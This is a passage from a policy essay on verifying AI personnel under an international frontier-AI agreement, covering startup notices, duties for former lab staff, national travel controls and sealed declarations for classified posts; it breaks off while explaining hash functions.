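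The form can be short. The authority needs the founders' identifiers, a contact, a country, a brief description of the work and an estimate of computing use. It doesn't need the valuation, the investors' names or the business plan. A company without a name could use a reference number. A founder could fill this in within an hour. Penalties should be light for a first late notice, since a new company has no compliance staff, and heavier for a founder who ignores a reminder.

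The authority could also keep the notice sealed. Its software would use the identifiers to mark the founders as accounted for, but officials wouldn't read the rest until the company had been publicly announced or 90 days had passed. They could open it earlier if a query arose, and the seal would end as soon as covered work began. Negotiators would have to write an exception for this, because the MIRI draft requires the technical body to share everything it receives with the American and Chinese governments.

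A government could exploit a seal by registering a front company, which could make it seem for up to 90 days that thirty people were accounted for. Inspectors should therefore keep the right to interview the founders during that period, but only about matters related to the agreement.

These measures wouldn't remove every risk of a leak. But an agreement that restricted frontier AI would already prevent many neolabs from doing what their founders intended, and a one-page form would deter founders very little beyond that. The objection is stronger for small companies that turn out to be exempt, because they would bear the trouble even though they had done nothing the agreement restricts. A single notice is about as much as the rule can justifiably require of them.

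### Closures and acquisitions

Radical expects most neolabs to fall short of the frontier. In its middle scenario, a larger company absorbs the staff and technology. In its worst case, the money runs out, the staff go back to the big labs and the intellectual property goes unused. An authority that recorded only foundings would gradually fill its list with companies that no longer existed.

Many founders do end up at the large labs. Startups.RIP's *Where YC Founders Went Next* (2026), an unofficial ledger, traces 105 founders from the start-up programme Y Combinator to OpenAI (70) or Anthropic (35). It covers two decades and includes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Most of these start-ups were probably never near frontier AI, and their founders would have been new to the list when they joined a lab.

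An acquisition can bring in a group of such people. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a four-year-old biotechnology software company, in October 2026, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026), a machine-written summary. The purchase alone wouldn't make anyone at Orchestra Bio a covered person, since that depends on access to a covered project. If an acquired company had its own covered project, it and the buyer would file the same joint report as for a licence-and-hire deal.

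Closures are harder to handle, because the person who should file the last report may already have another job. The company should file it before letting its last employees go, and include their next employers, where known, and the location of any trained models. The founders should remain personally responsible for the report until the authority confirms receipt. If they forget, the monthly statements will stop, and the authority can ask the company registry and the cloud provider whether anything is left of the company. The authority should visit any company that has stopped reporting but still rents thousands of chips.

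## Obligations after people leave covered projects

A researcher who leaves a covered project to teach, retire or take a year off no longer belongs on a declaration of current staff. But they still know how to train a large model, and a government recruiting for a secret project would look for people with that skill. An agreement could therefore include obligations that continue after someone leaves.

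The duties could end on the day of departure, after a fixed number of years, when the person's knowledge is out of date, or only at death. Article IX of the MIRI draft sets no time limit for monitoring past researchers, so in effect the monitoring lasts for life.

### What former staff might have to do

Reporting a new job takes a few minutes and gives inspectors most of what they need to tell a career change from a disappearance. Reporting travel is a bigger burden and reveals less, because someone can join a secret project without leaving their home city, and most foreign trips are holidays, conferences or family visits. Taiwan and South Korea regulate the travel or job changes of some technology experts, but requiring all former AI staff to report their travel would mostly produce reports that inspectors don't need.

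Staying available for interview is a light duty for most people, because inspectors would call only a few of them. Former staff may talk more freely than people whose pay still depends on the employer. This duty could reasonably outlast the others, because a person's memory of a project in 2027 may matter to an inquiry in 2033, even if their technical skills are out of date by then.

A ban on former staff doing restricted work would add almost nothing, since an agreement that prohibits such work would prohibit it for everyone. The ban would matter only if it also kept them out of related work that is permitted, such as building large models for drug discovery. It would then resemble a non-compete clause enforced by a government. It might also backfire, because people with no legal use for their skills have more reason to consider an illegal offer.

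Suppose Ines Novak, the invented researcher who left Lab A on 1 September, had become a physics teacher instead of joining Lab B. Under a three-year duty to report jobs and give interviews, she would confirm each September that she was still teaching and give a current e-mail address. She could travel freely, and inspectors would never contact her school.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

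The argument for tracking people after they leave covered projects is that they take their knowledge with them. An employer can close their accounts and take back their laptops, but it can't remove what they know, such as how to rescue a failing training run.

If AI methods change fast enough, however, that knowledge should lose its value. Researchers measure the speed of change by how much less computing it takes each year to reach the same ability, and their estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a reduction of roughly 2- to 6-fold a year, from a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 6-fold, but its results for three families of models range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

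Suppose that knowledge counts as outdated once a person using only the methods they knew at departure would need *F* times as much computing as an up-to-date rival. If the computing requirement falls by a factor of *k* each year, this takes

*t* = ln(*F*)/ln(*k*)

years. With *F* set at 100, knowledge would expire after 6.6 years if *k* is 2, after 2.6 years if it is 6, and after 1.1 years if it is 60. Negotiators could hardly choose an expiry date from estimates that differ by a factor of almost six.

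A more basic problem is that the formula measures how far someone has fallen behind the frontier, not how much harm they could do. A method that can train a dangerous model in 2027 can still train one in 2032 with the same amount of computing. If the agreement succeeded in stopping research on better algorithms, *k* would fall to 1 and ln(*k*) to 0, so under the formula the knowledge would never expire. If research continued and people published the results, former staff could keep up by reading them.

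Some evidence suggests that people who leave covered projects are less dangerous than they seem. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gains from better algorithms may depend on scale, so developers with the most computing power have benefited most. Much of what people learn at a large lab may therefore be of little use to a small team without a large cluster. A state could supply the cluster, but inspectors could then look for the chips. However, *The Closing Window* describes how continued progress could eventually let people train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, which would make tracking people more important.

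A rule that lasts until a former staff member's knowledge is outdated has no usable end date. A fixed term is cruder, but everyone can work out when it ends.

### How many former staff a rule would track

Zeki's data covers 20,900 researchers and engineers. If that headcount stays constant and 20%, or about 4,200 people, leave each year, a duty lasting three years after departure would cover about 12,500 former staff at any time. A five-year duty would cover 20,900 former staff, so including current staff, the authority would have to track twice as many people as the companies employ.

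People who leave for another covered employer stay on the combined list as current staff, so they need no separate duty. If they make up 60 per cent of leavers everywhere, as they do at DeepMind, only the other 40 per cent need tracking.

| Length of duty | All leavers, constant headcount | Leavers not on another list, constant headcount | All leavers, 23% growth | Leavers not on another list, 23% growth |
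|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,200 | 1,700 | 3,800 | 1,500 |
| 3 years | 12,500 | 5,000 | 9,300 | 3,700 |
| 5 years | 20,900 | 8,400 | 13,000 | 5,200 |

The last two columns assume that headcount grew by 23 per cent a year to reach 20,900, as in the base case for update intervals. Growth lowers the figures because people who left several years ago came from a smaller workforce. All the figures are slightly too high because some leavers come back.

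If headcount stayed constant and the duty lasted for life, the authority would add about 1,700 people a year to the former staff it follows. If they lived for another 40 years on average, it would eventually be following about 67,000 former staff, more than three for each current staff member. Most of them would have left the field decades earlier.

Limiting the duty to people with the most relevant skills would shorten the list. Nolan reports that 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 specialised in large language models or multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound. That share of 4,200 leavers a year is about 800 people. The proportion is probably much higher at OpenAI and Anthropic, which do less research in other fields.

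If an agreement shut down most frontier research and the 20,900 covered staff fell by 90 per cent in the first year, there would be 18,800 former staff and only 2,100 current ones. Few of those leaving could move to another covered employer, because the others would be shrinking too. Any fixed term for their obligations would also end for nearly all of them within the same twelve months. Negotiators should plan for this case rather than the one in the table, because a strict agreement would create it.

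### The American rule for former intelligence staff

The United States already imposes obligations on some intelligence staff after they leave, under section 3073a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. The law covers people whose posts gave them access to especially sensitive sources, methods or other secrets, and the head of each agency decides which posts count. A directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, tells agency heads to consider the clearance a post requires and whether access was continuous or limited to a single briefing. An AI agreement could use a similar test to exempt a contractor who spent two days on a covered project.

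People who have held these posts may never do work related to security, intelligence or the military for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba or Syria. For other foreign governments, the ban lasts 30 months. Both bans cover advice as well as employment and extend to companies that a foreign government controls or mostly funds.

An agency head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time, after deciding that the job will not harm national security. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30-month ban. Congress relaxed the test for waivers in December 2024. Under the earlier procedure in the directive, the agency and the director's office each aimed to process an application within 60 days, so someone with a job offer could wait four months for an answer, and could not appeal a refusal.

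The reporting duty has no end date. Anyone who takes a job of this kind must report it when they accept it and again every year. Deliberately failing to report can bring up to five years in prison and the loss of any security clearance. The report can be simple. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* gives former staff of the department's intelligence office an e-mail address to write to.

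Former staff who join an American bank or become teachers have nothing to report under this law. This spares most people from filing, but someone who files no report may either have no foreign job or be hiding one. Inspectors looking for a missing AI team would need a yearly confirmation from all former staff, including those whose circumstances had not changed.

How well former staff comply with the law is unknown. By 31 March each year, the Director of National Intelligence must tell Congress how many former employees hold such jobs, and for which employers and governments. The director must also certify that the agencies have adequate systems for collecting reports and that, to the agencies' knowledge, everyone in such a job complies. But the count can include only people the agencies know about, and an agency that never looked for violations would probably not know of any. The law is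 therefore a good model for drafting a similar rule for AI staff, but its existence does not show that such a rule would work.

The duties have also grown. The first version, which Congress passed in December 2014, required people to report foreign government jobs for only two years after leaving, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*. By the end of 2022, Congress had removed the time limit and added both bans. AI researchers who are promised a three-year term would have good reason to want it written into the treaty, where one legislature can't extend it.

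### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) paid weapons scientists to do civilian research instead of imposing duties on them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the center in 1992, after the Soviet Union's collapse had cut the pay of thousands of these scientists. The center sent the money straight to their bank accounts. According to ISTC, more than 76,000 scientists had received research grants totaling $569.4 million by December 2017, or about $7,500 per scientist.

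GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the usual grant for a senior weapons scientist at $20 to $22 a day, tax free. This was attractive when the average wage in Russia was about $4 a day.

It is harder to establish whether the grants kept scientists away from states of concern. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in such a state. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk by Ball, breaks down the results for the sample of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists. It reports that 12 per cent of those who had received Western grants were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work, compared with 25 per cent of those who had not, and that Ball concluded the programmes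 work.

The survey can't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. It recorded only what people said they might do. Scientists who seek Western partners may already be less inclined to work for North Korea, so the grants need not explain the whole difference. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, which presumably employed many of the scientists who worried Western governments most. The State Department's ISTC programme also paid for the survey, so it had an interest in the answer.

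*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) deals better with the problem of who applies. It covers a different programme, in which the financier George Soros gave $500 grants, about a year's salary, to scientists with at least three recent papers in recognised journals. Ganguli compared people just above and just below that threshold, who should otherwise have been much alike. The grants more than doubled the number of papers these scientists published and kept people in science, particularly outside Moscow. They seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow. A later version, published in an economics journal (Ganguli, 2017), also found that the grants kept people in science and that the effects lasted.

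Larger grants for research teams seem to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing stayed attractive to foreign employers. The recipients were basic researchers rather than weapons scientists, but an AI programme could face a similar problem. Paying former lab staff to do permitted AI research would keep them in contact with the authorities but also keep their skills current.

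### What the ISTC knew about the people it paid

The ISTC was much less useful for tracking people. GAO found in 2001 that the State Department did not know how many senior weapons scientists there were or where they all worked. Estimates of their number ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. American-funded projects at the ISTC and its sister organisation in Ukraine had employed about 9,700 of them, or roughly 12 to 32 per cent. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

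The centers' staff interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with financial reports and visited each project at least once, giving the institutes 20 to 35 days' notice of each visit. But 75 per cent of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked on them for 100 days or fewer in 2000. GAO explains that auditors had no right to ask what people did for the rest of the year or after a project ended. The contracts did not prohibit scientists from continuing weapons research for their own institutes.

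The International Science and Technology Center was not meant to track anyone full-time. Its officials stressed that they had never aimed to stop all weapons scientists from working on weapons, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996). The State Department thought it would be impractical to follow scientists outside the projects. An AI agreement that relied on grants for information about former staff would need contracts that include a right to ask about their other work.

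A similar programme at the US Department of Energy often paid the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to 6,453 people on 97 projects and found that 54 per cent had never claimed any weapons experience and that 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials had trouble checking backgrounds, partly because the Russian government would not provide résumés. The department also had no criteria for deciding when a person or institute no longer needed support. GAO later recorded that, after the audit, the department reviewed all its past payments and cancelled two projects at an institute of possible concern.

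A personnel declaration would let the authority limit payments to people who had been listed, but it would not protect the programme if a government withdrew. In 2010, 342 of the ISTC's 448 continuing projects were in Russia, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. Russia's president signed a decree to withdraw that August, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015.

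### Objections to following people

Privacy is the most obvious objection, since nearly everyone on a list of former staff will have done nothing wrong. The authority should have to justify each piece of information it holds. An identifier, a means of contact, the current employer and the date of the last confirmation are enough to show that someone is accounted for. The only protection in Article IX of MIRI's online treaty is that reports should keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible", which leaves officials to decide what is possible. A firm deletion date would protect people better, but the authority can't set one if the duty lasts for life.

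Former staff may also fear losing the freedom to choose their work. A duty to report a job doesn't stop anyone from taking it, but an employer might avoid an applicant who seemed likely to attract inspectors. The authority should therefore contact the person, not the new employer, unless it has specific grounds for suspicion. Some experts may accept stricter limits. Most of the Russian scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, but they had grown up in a system of state secrecy, and AI researchers at private companies may well feel differently.

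Some people may object that their old jobs were legal when they took them, and this objection is harder to answer. The American law largely avoids the problem. Its permanent ban does not apply to people who left before the new rules took effect, and people in covered posts had between 30 and 60 days to opt out by giving up the post. An AI agreement with the same terms would exempt the people who built today's models, and anyone who opted out by giving up a post would still know what they learned there.

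The best reply is to keep the duty too light to reasonably count as a punishment. The duty should also reach back only a few years. With 23 per cent growth, including everyone who left in the three years before an agreement would add at most about 9,300 people, and fewer if many had joined other covered employers. The starting date should fall before negotiators announce the terms, so that people can't escape the duty by resigning early.

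Some people might avoid covered work if it came with years of paperwork. This would matter little for frontier research, which the agreement is meant to reduce. But monitored projects would also need safety researchers and engineers to secure the models, and deterring them would do real harm. Nobody has measured how large this effect would be. A lifelong duty backed by prison might put people off these jobs, but filing a yearly form for three years seems unlikely to change anyone's career plans.

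The strongest reason to limit reporting on former staff is that repressive governments could abuse it. Such a government could use a list of former staff to find out where its most skilled AI researchers live, then pressure them into secret work or threaten the families of those who had emigrated. These governments can already watch people at home, but an agreement would make the surveillance look respectable and could give them new information about people abroad. People who have left a country should therefore report directly to the verification authority, which should never pass their contact details to their former government. This would require another exception to the MIRI draft's data-sharing rule.

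### Legal duties or paid registration

An agreement could pay former staff a small fee for confirming their details each year, instead of threatening them with penalties. Paying $1,000 each to the 5,000 people under a three-year duty would cost about $5 million a year. Paying the same fee to the 18,800 people who would leave if covered staff fell by 90 per cent would cost $18.8 million, less than the $25.5 million that the ISTC awarded in 2010.

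The thousand-dollar fee would pay for information but would not secure loyalty. It means little to researchers whom companies pay millions, and a government that wanted to recruit them could easily offer more. Matching the old salaries of 18,800 people, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost about $5.6 billion a year. If parties wanted to support people who had lost their work, as the ISTC did, they could probably afford to do so only for the few hundred most critical to frontier development.

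Paying people to send in confirmations after they leave gives them a reason to keep their contact details current, and honest former staff would resent being paid much less than being threatened. But anyone who joined a secret project would happily give up a $1,000 payment. Confirmation should therefore be a legal duty, so that an unexplained gap is a breach that inspectors can ask about. In a voluntary register, a missing confirmation would prove nothing, because people could decline to take part.

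The two approaches work best together. Former staff would be legally required to confirm their details once a year and would receive the fee if they did so on time. Those who ignored a reminder would pay a modest fine, and only deliberate false statements would bring criminal penalties. The American maximum for deliberately failing to report is five years in prison, which would be out of proportion for a former employee who now teaches school and refuses to send in a form.

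If former staff confirmed their details only once a year and changed jobs at a rate of 0.20 a year, 18 per cent of the entries would show an old employer just before the next confirmation. Anyone who takes a new job in AI should therefore report it within 30 days, unless a covered employer has already reported their arrival. Other job changes could wait for the yearly form.

Three years is a reasonable term for most people because it covers the period when their skills are most current and keeps the list manageable. Their knowledge would go out of date more slowly under a successful agreement, so the authority should be able to extend the term for the few hundred most critical people, one year at a time. It should have to give each of them a reason, and they should be able to appeal.

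The authority would still have to look for people who did not reply. If 5 per cent of 18,800 former staff ignored every reminder, it would have about 940 people to trace in a year. At two hours each, this would be roughly one full-time job. Most of them would probably have changed their e-mail address.

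## Reporting moves abroad and into government work

An agency that follows researchers through payroll and tax records loses track of them when they emigrate, because the records stop and the agency can no longer compel anyone to answer. Someone who takes a secret government job can also disappear from the list, because the government knows where the person is but may not want to tell its rivals.

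### How a handover between countries would work

When a researcher moves between two parties, one national agency can report the departure and the other the arrival, as two employers do when someone changes jobs. Suppose a researcher, Lin Qiao, leaves a covered project in California for one in Beijing. Her contract ends on 1 June. By 11 June the lab reports her departure through the American agency, giving China as her destination and 1 September as her expected start date. In late August, before opening her account, her new employer reports her through the Chinese agency. The verification authority matches the two reports by her identifier and closes the case.

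If China has confirmed nothing by 1 October, the authority asks where Lin is. It should write to her first and then to both governments. A late visa or a sick parent will explain most of these gaps.

Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, both governments must notify the inspectorate at least 30 days before a transfer of the most tightly controlled chemicals. But researchers are not shipped like chemicals, so Lin's departure report should only record that her post has ended. It should not be an application for permission, and neither government should be able to delay her move by filing late.

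The report should also depend on her job rather than on whether she crosses a border, because some countries couldn't report exits reliably. The United States, for example, doesn't routinely inspect the passports of people flying out and relies largely on airlines' passenger lists.

A handover between rival countries is harder to fake than double reporting inside one country, because a government can't make its rival report a false arrival. The authority should tell the American agency only that Lin is accounted for, and withhold her contact details.

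### How often leading researchers change country

The number of handovers would probably be small. In 2025 Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019. They found 87 still at American institutions. If people leave at a constant rate, that is

−ln(0.87)/6 ≈ 0.023

or about 2.3 per cent a year. A party with 5,000 covered staff who all moved at that rate would report about 115 exits a year, roughly two a week.

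This is a rough guide at best. Comparing two dates misses anyone who left and came back, and most of the period came before the current hiring boom and China's recent travel curbs. Other nationalities may move more or less often.

Far more researchers have moved abroad at some point in their lives. The think tank MacroPolo sorted authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by where they took their first degree. In the top tier, 42 per cent worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55 per cent in 2019. The two findings are compatible because many people move abroad as students, years before any lab would list them on a declaration.

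MacroPolo also found that 38 per cent of the top-tier researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. An American declaration would therefore name many people with relatives in China, and anyone handling it would have to consider what the Chinese government could do with their names.

### Non-parties, remote work and dual nationality

If Lin moves to a country outside the agreement, nobody there has to confirm her arrival. The American agency can still report her exit, but only Lin can say where she went. She would have to give the same yearly confirmation as other former staff. The United States could fine a citizen who ignored this requirement, but it could do little to a foreign national who never comes back.

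The authority could check what people report against public sources. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already collects and analyses open scientific literature for its nuclear safeguards, and suggests doing the same with public AI research. This would find people who keep publishing, but they are the least worrying. One silent emigrant would rarely justify more than a letter. If five people from one project moved to the same non-party within a year, the authority should ask that country's government about them, though it could refuse to answer. If the parties controlled most of the supply of advanced chips, they could make answering a condition of selling chips to that country.

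Remote workers can take jobs with foreign employers without moving. An engineer in Warsaw might leave a Polish lab on Friday and start work for one in San Francisco on Monday. The United States, where the company runs the project, would report her new post. Poland would confirm that she lives there, because inspectors would need its cooperation to interview her. If the new employer were in a non-party country, that country would report nothing. The Polish tax office might notice the foreign salary only a year later, so the engineer should have to report the job herself.

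The simplest rule for people with two nationalities is to list them by where they work. Otherwise both states might list the same person, or each might omit her because it expects the other to list her. Each person should have one identifier that covers both passports, so that she can't appear as two people.

Nationality still matters, because governments disagree about who their citizens are. China's new exit rules apply to Chinese citizens, and Beijing's nationality law counts Taiwanese people among them (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan has warned its people to take extra care when visiting China, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Suppose a Taiwanese researcher at a Californian lab visited Shanghai and Chinese officials stopped her from leaving. The lab would report a long absence, and the authority would have to ask China about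 someone on the American declaration whom China considers its own citizen.

Interviews raise a related problem if the researcher's home state is allowed to send an observer. A researcher who has fled that country may strongly object to having its official in the room. Researchers should be able to choose which government sends an observer, or refuse one.

### Travel controls in China

Some governments already track their technology experts, mainly to stop knowledge from leaving. China appears to have gone furthest with AI staff. In March 2025 it only advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and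 DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Government agencies had selected those they considered strategically important to the country.

*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) points out that Beijing had for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state companies. The focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new. The travel curbs covered founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority or by role. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes companies asking top researchers to surrender their passports.

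On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to a Taiwanese summary of the report, *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). This was not a complete travel ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Officials planned to restrict more people over time, according to a Ukrainian summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (InternetUA, 2026).

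All these accounts of the approval rule rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they don't corroborate one another. The reports are plausible because the Chinese government had acted openly in a related case. In April it demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore, and Nusca reports that it stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China.

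China's published law is narrower. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with an English translation. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other departments may impose exit bans on citizens who break rules on export controls or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. Under Article 6, officials need not tell people about a ban if doing so could affect national security.

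*841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, explains that the regulation adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. China's internet regulator also said that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But the approvals that Bloomberg described apply to people who have not been accused of breaking any rule, so they must have some other basis. They may extend the older practice for state employees.

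### Rules in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has published its full rule in Article 9 of its law on relations with mainland China (全國法規資料庫's *臺灣地區與大陸地區人民關係條例* is the official text). The article covers people whose organisations receive more than a set level of government funding for work on "national core key technologies". Before they travel to mainland China, they need permission from a committee that includes the interior and justice ministries and the National Security Bureau. The rule also applies for three years after they leave the work or the funding ends. When they return, they must report to the body that employed or funded them. Fines start at NT$2 million (about $65,000), according to the Liberty Times.

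This rule doesn't cover people whose work has no government funding, or travel to any other country. A chip engineer in Taipei can move to California without asking the committee. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026) write in *Investing In... 2026* that the government announced its first 22 core technologies in December 2023. Their examples include semiconductors, space and information security, but not AI.

Taiwan's National Immigration Agency also has a standard letter, the *Notice of Prohibiting Entry to the Mainland Area*, informing people under the travel rules that the law applies to them and that they may not travel without approval. Under China's Article 6, by contrast, a researcher might learn of an exit ban only at the airport.

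South Korea relies more on employers. Its *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022) lets a company that holds a strategic technology ask the industry minister to designate key staff as "specialized personnel". Under Article 14, the company may then sign contracts with them that restrict them from joining the same kind of business abroad for a set period. The contracts may also require them to give information about their next job after they leave.

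The company can ask the minister for a designated employee's immigration records if the employee consents or if there is a serious concern that technology will leak abroad. The justice ministry must supply the records unless it has a compelling reason not to. Article 14 does not require anyone to get approval before travelling. The version described here dates from December 2022. The Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024) lists a later one, so some details may have changed. The law firm Shin & Kim says the strategic list includes semiconductors, displays, batteries, biotechnology, robotics and defence. AI is not among the fields it names, but the government updates the list every year.

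Lists of this kind tend to grow. Besides the reported Chinese plans, Taiwan's cabinet approved draft amendments in December 2025 that would require legislators and more civil servants to get permission to travel to China, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The American reporting rule for former intelligence staff has also expanded.

### Keeping experts and accounting for them

A personnel declaration names everyone with a certain role, and rivals have to be able to check it. It succeeds if inspectors can find each person, wherever they live. A government might also list the experts it wants to keep from leaving. That list could contain the same names, but the government would choose them by their value, hide the list from rivals and succeed if nobody left.

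One list therefore can't simply serve as the other. China's reported list would leave out junior engineers on covered projects, and it may include executives whom no inspector needs to meet. Its existence would still help an agreement, because a government that decides person by person who may travel can't plausibly claim not to know who its leading AI researchers are.

Exit controls would also interfere with inspections. Scher and Thiergart want interviews to take place in neutral locations, which is impossible if an employer won't return the researcher's passport. A party should therefore have to let covered persons travel to interviews and bring close relatives. Otherwise, the researcher may fear that the government will retaliate against family left at home.

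Travel controls may make declarations less complete. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious Chinese specialists might now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave. Those who leave before they are important enough for a government list might never have held a covered post, so no departure report would show where they went. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

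### The right to leave

An agreement should not encourage these controls, because Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The United States and South Korea are parties to the covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

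The UN committee that interprets the covenant reads its national security exception narrowly, so the exception may not cover most AI researchers. In 1999 the committee said that holding state secrets does not by itself justify stopping someone from leaving a country. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result under a different treaty in *Bartik v Russia* (2006). Russia had refused to let a former employee of a state rocket company travel abroad until five years after he resigned. The court found a violation, partly because he could have passed on secrets without leaving the country.

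That reasoning applies better to secrets than to skills. A researcher can e-mail a training recipe without leaving the country, but the ability to rescue a failing training run leaves with the researcher. A government could argue that only a travel ban would prevent the loss of such people. But the covenant does not list keeping a competitive workforce among the permitted reasons for restricting departure, so the government would have to show that each person's departure threatened security.

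A duty to report a move interferes with the right to leave a country much less than a duty to ask permission, as long as reporting can't delay the journey. The agreement should state that nothing in it authorises a party to stop anyone from leaving. Otherwise, a government could justify an exit ban as a way to keep its declaration accurate.

### The problem of classified posts

Many government AI jobs are public knowledge, so a declaration could record a move into one of them without harming anyone. For example, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute.

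A classified post is much harder to declare. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of names to decide whom to bribe, blackmail or hack, and naming someone who works under a false identity could put them in physical danger. But if governments could leave out everyone with a classified job, the agreement would exempt the projects that inspectors fear most, and a government could exempt any other project by classifying it.

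Readers can notice who is missing from a list. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed a similar absence in 1942. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and while stationed near Voronezh as an air force lieutenant, he went to the university library to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

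He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to withhold such papers, and by 1942 many of them were working on the bomb. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume that September. But Soviet spies had reported on the British project in 1941, so the letter was not the only reason for the decision and may not have been the main one.

The inference worked because physicists had published freely until then, so their silence stood out. Silence from AI researchers would stand out less, because AI companies already keep much of their research private and a researcher who stops publishing may only have left a university. A personnel declaration would record each person's post, so a disappearance from it would be noticeable.

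A disappearance is still only evidence. Suppose inspectors think there is a 1 per cent chance that a country has a secret project, and that a team of thirty is twenty times as likely to vanish without explanation if it does. After such a disappearance, the chance is

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 0.17

or 17 per cent. That justifies urgent questions, but most such alarms would be false.

A government that hires thirty well-known researchers for permitted classified work should worry about those false alarms. Its rivals will probably notice the gaps and may suspect something worse than the truth. The government therefore has its own reason to want a way to account for these researchers without naming them.

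### Four ways to declare classified staff

The table compares what an agreement could require for classified posts on covered projects.

| Option | What rivals learn | Can inspectors trace a missing researcher? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entry | Name, employer and project | Yes | Exposes staff to foreign intelligence services |
| Sealed entry, opened on challenge | At most, the number of staff | Yes, if they ask about that person | The government can still leave people out |
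| Headcount only | The number of staff | No | Nobody can check the number against names |
| National security exclusion | Nothing | No | The government alone decides what to exclude |

A headcount is easy to agree on and somewhat useful. If thirty people left declared labs in March and a government's classified headcount rose by thirty in April, inspectors would have a likely explanation for the departures. But a government with 200 people could report 170, and to expose the lie an insider would have to count everyone instead of naming one missing colleague.

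The United States applies the reporting and access rules in its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency except where they would give the agency access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to related places and information. The United States decides for itself when this national security exclusion applies.

The exclusion does little harm there because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, so the agency isn't trying to establish that the country has no weapons programme. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons get no such exclusion in their protocols. Every party to an AI agreement would be in the same position as those states, because inspectors would be checking that no government, including the American one, was secretly doing restricted work. A similar exclusion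 would leave them very little to verify.

The best compromise is to use sealed entries for people in classified posts and named entries for everyone else. A narrow exception could cover people who work under a false identity, but few people who train large models need one.

### How a sealed entry works

In 2019 Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a cryptographic escrow for treaty declarations. A state commits to a complete declaration at the start but reveals the sensitive parts one at a time, as inspections and negotiations advance. Their example was a list of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons. North Korea would be unlikely to hand over the full list at the start of talks because it could serve as a list of targets. They noted that the method could work for any agreement that involves sensitive information.

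It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

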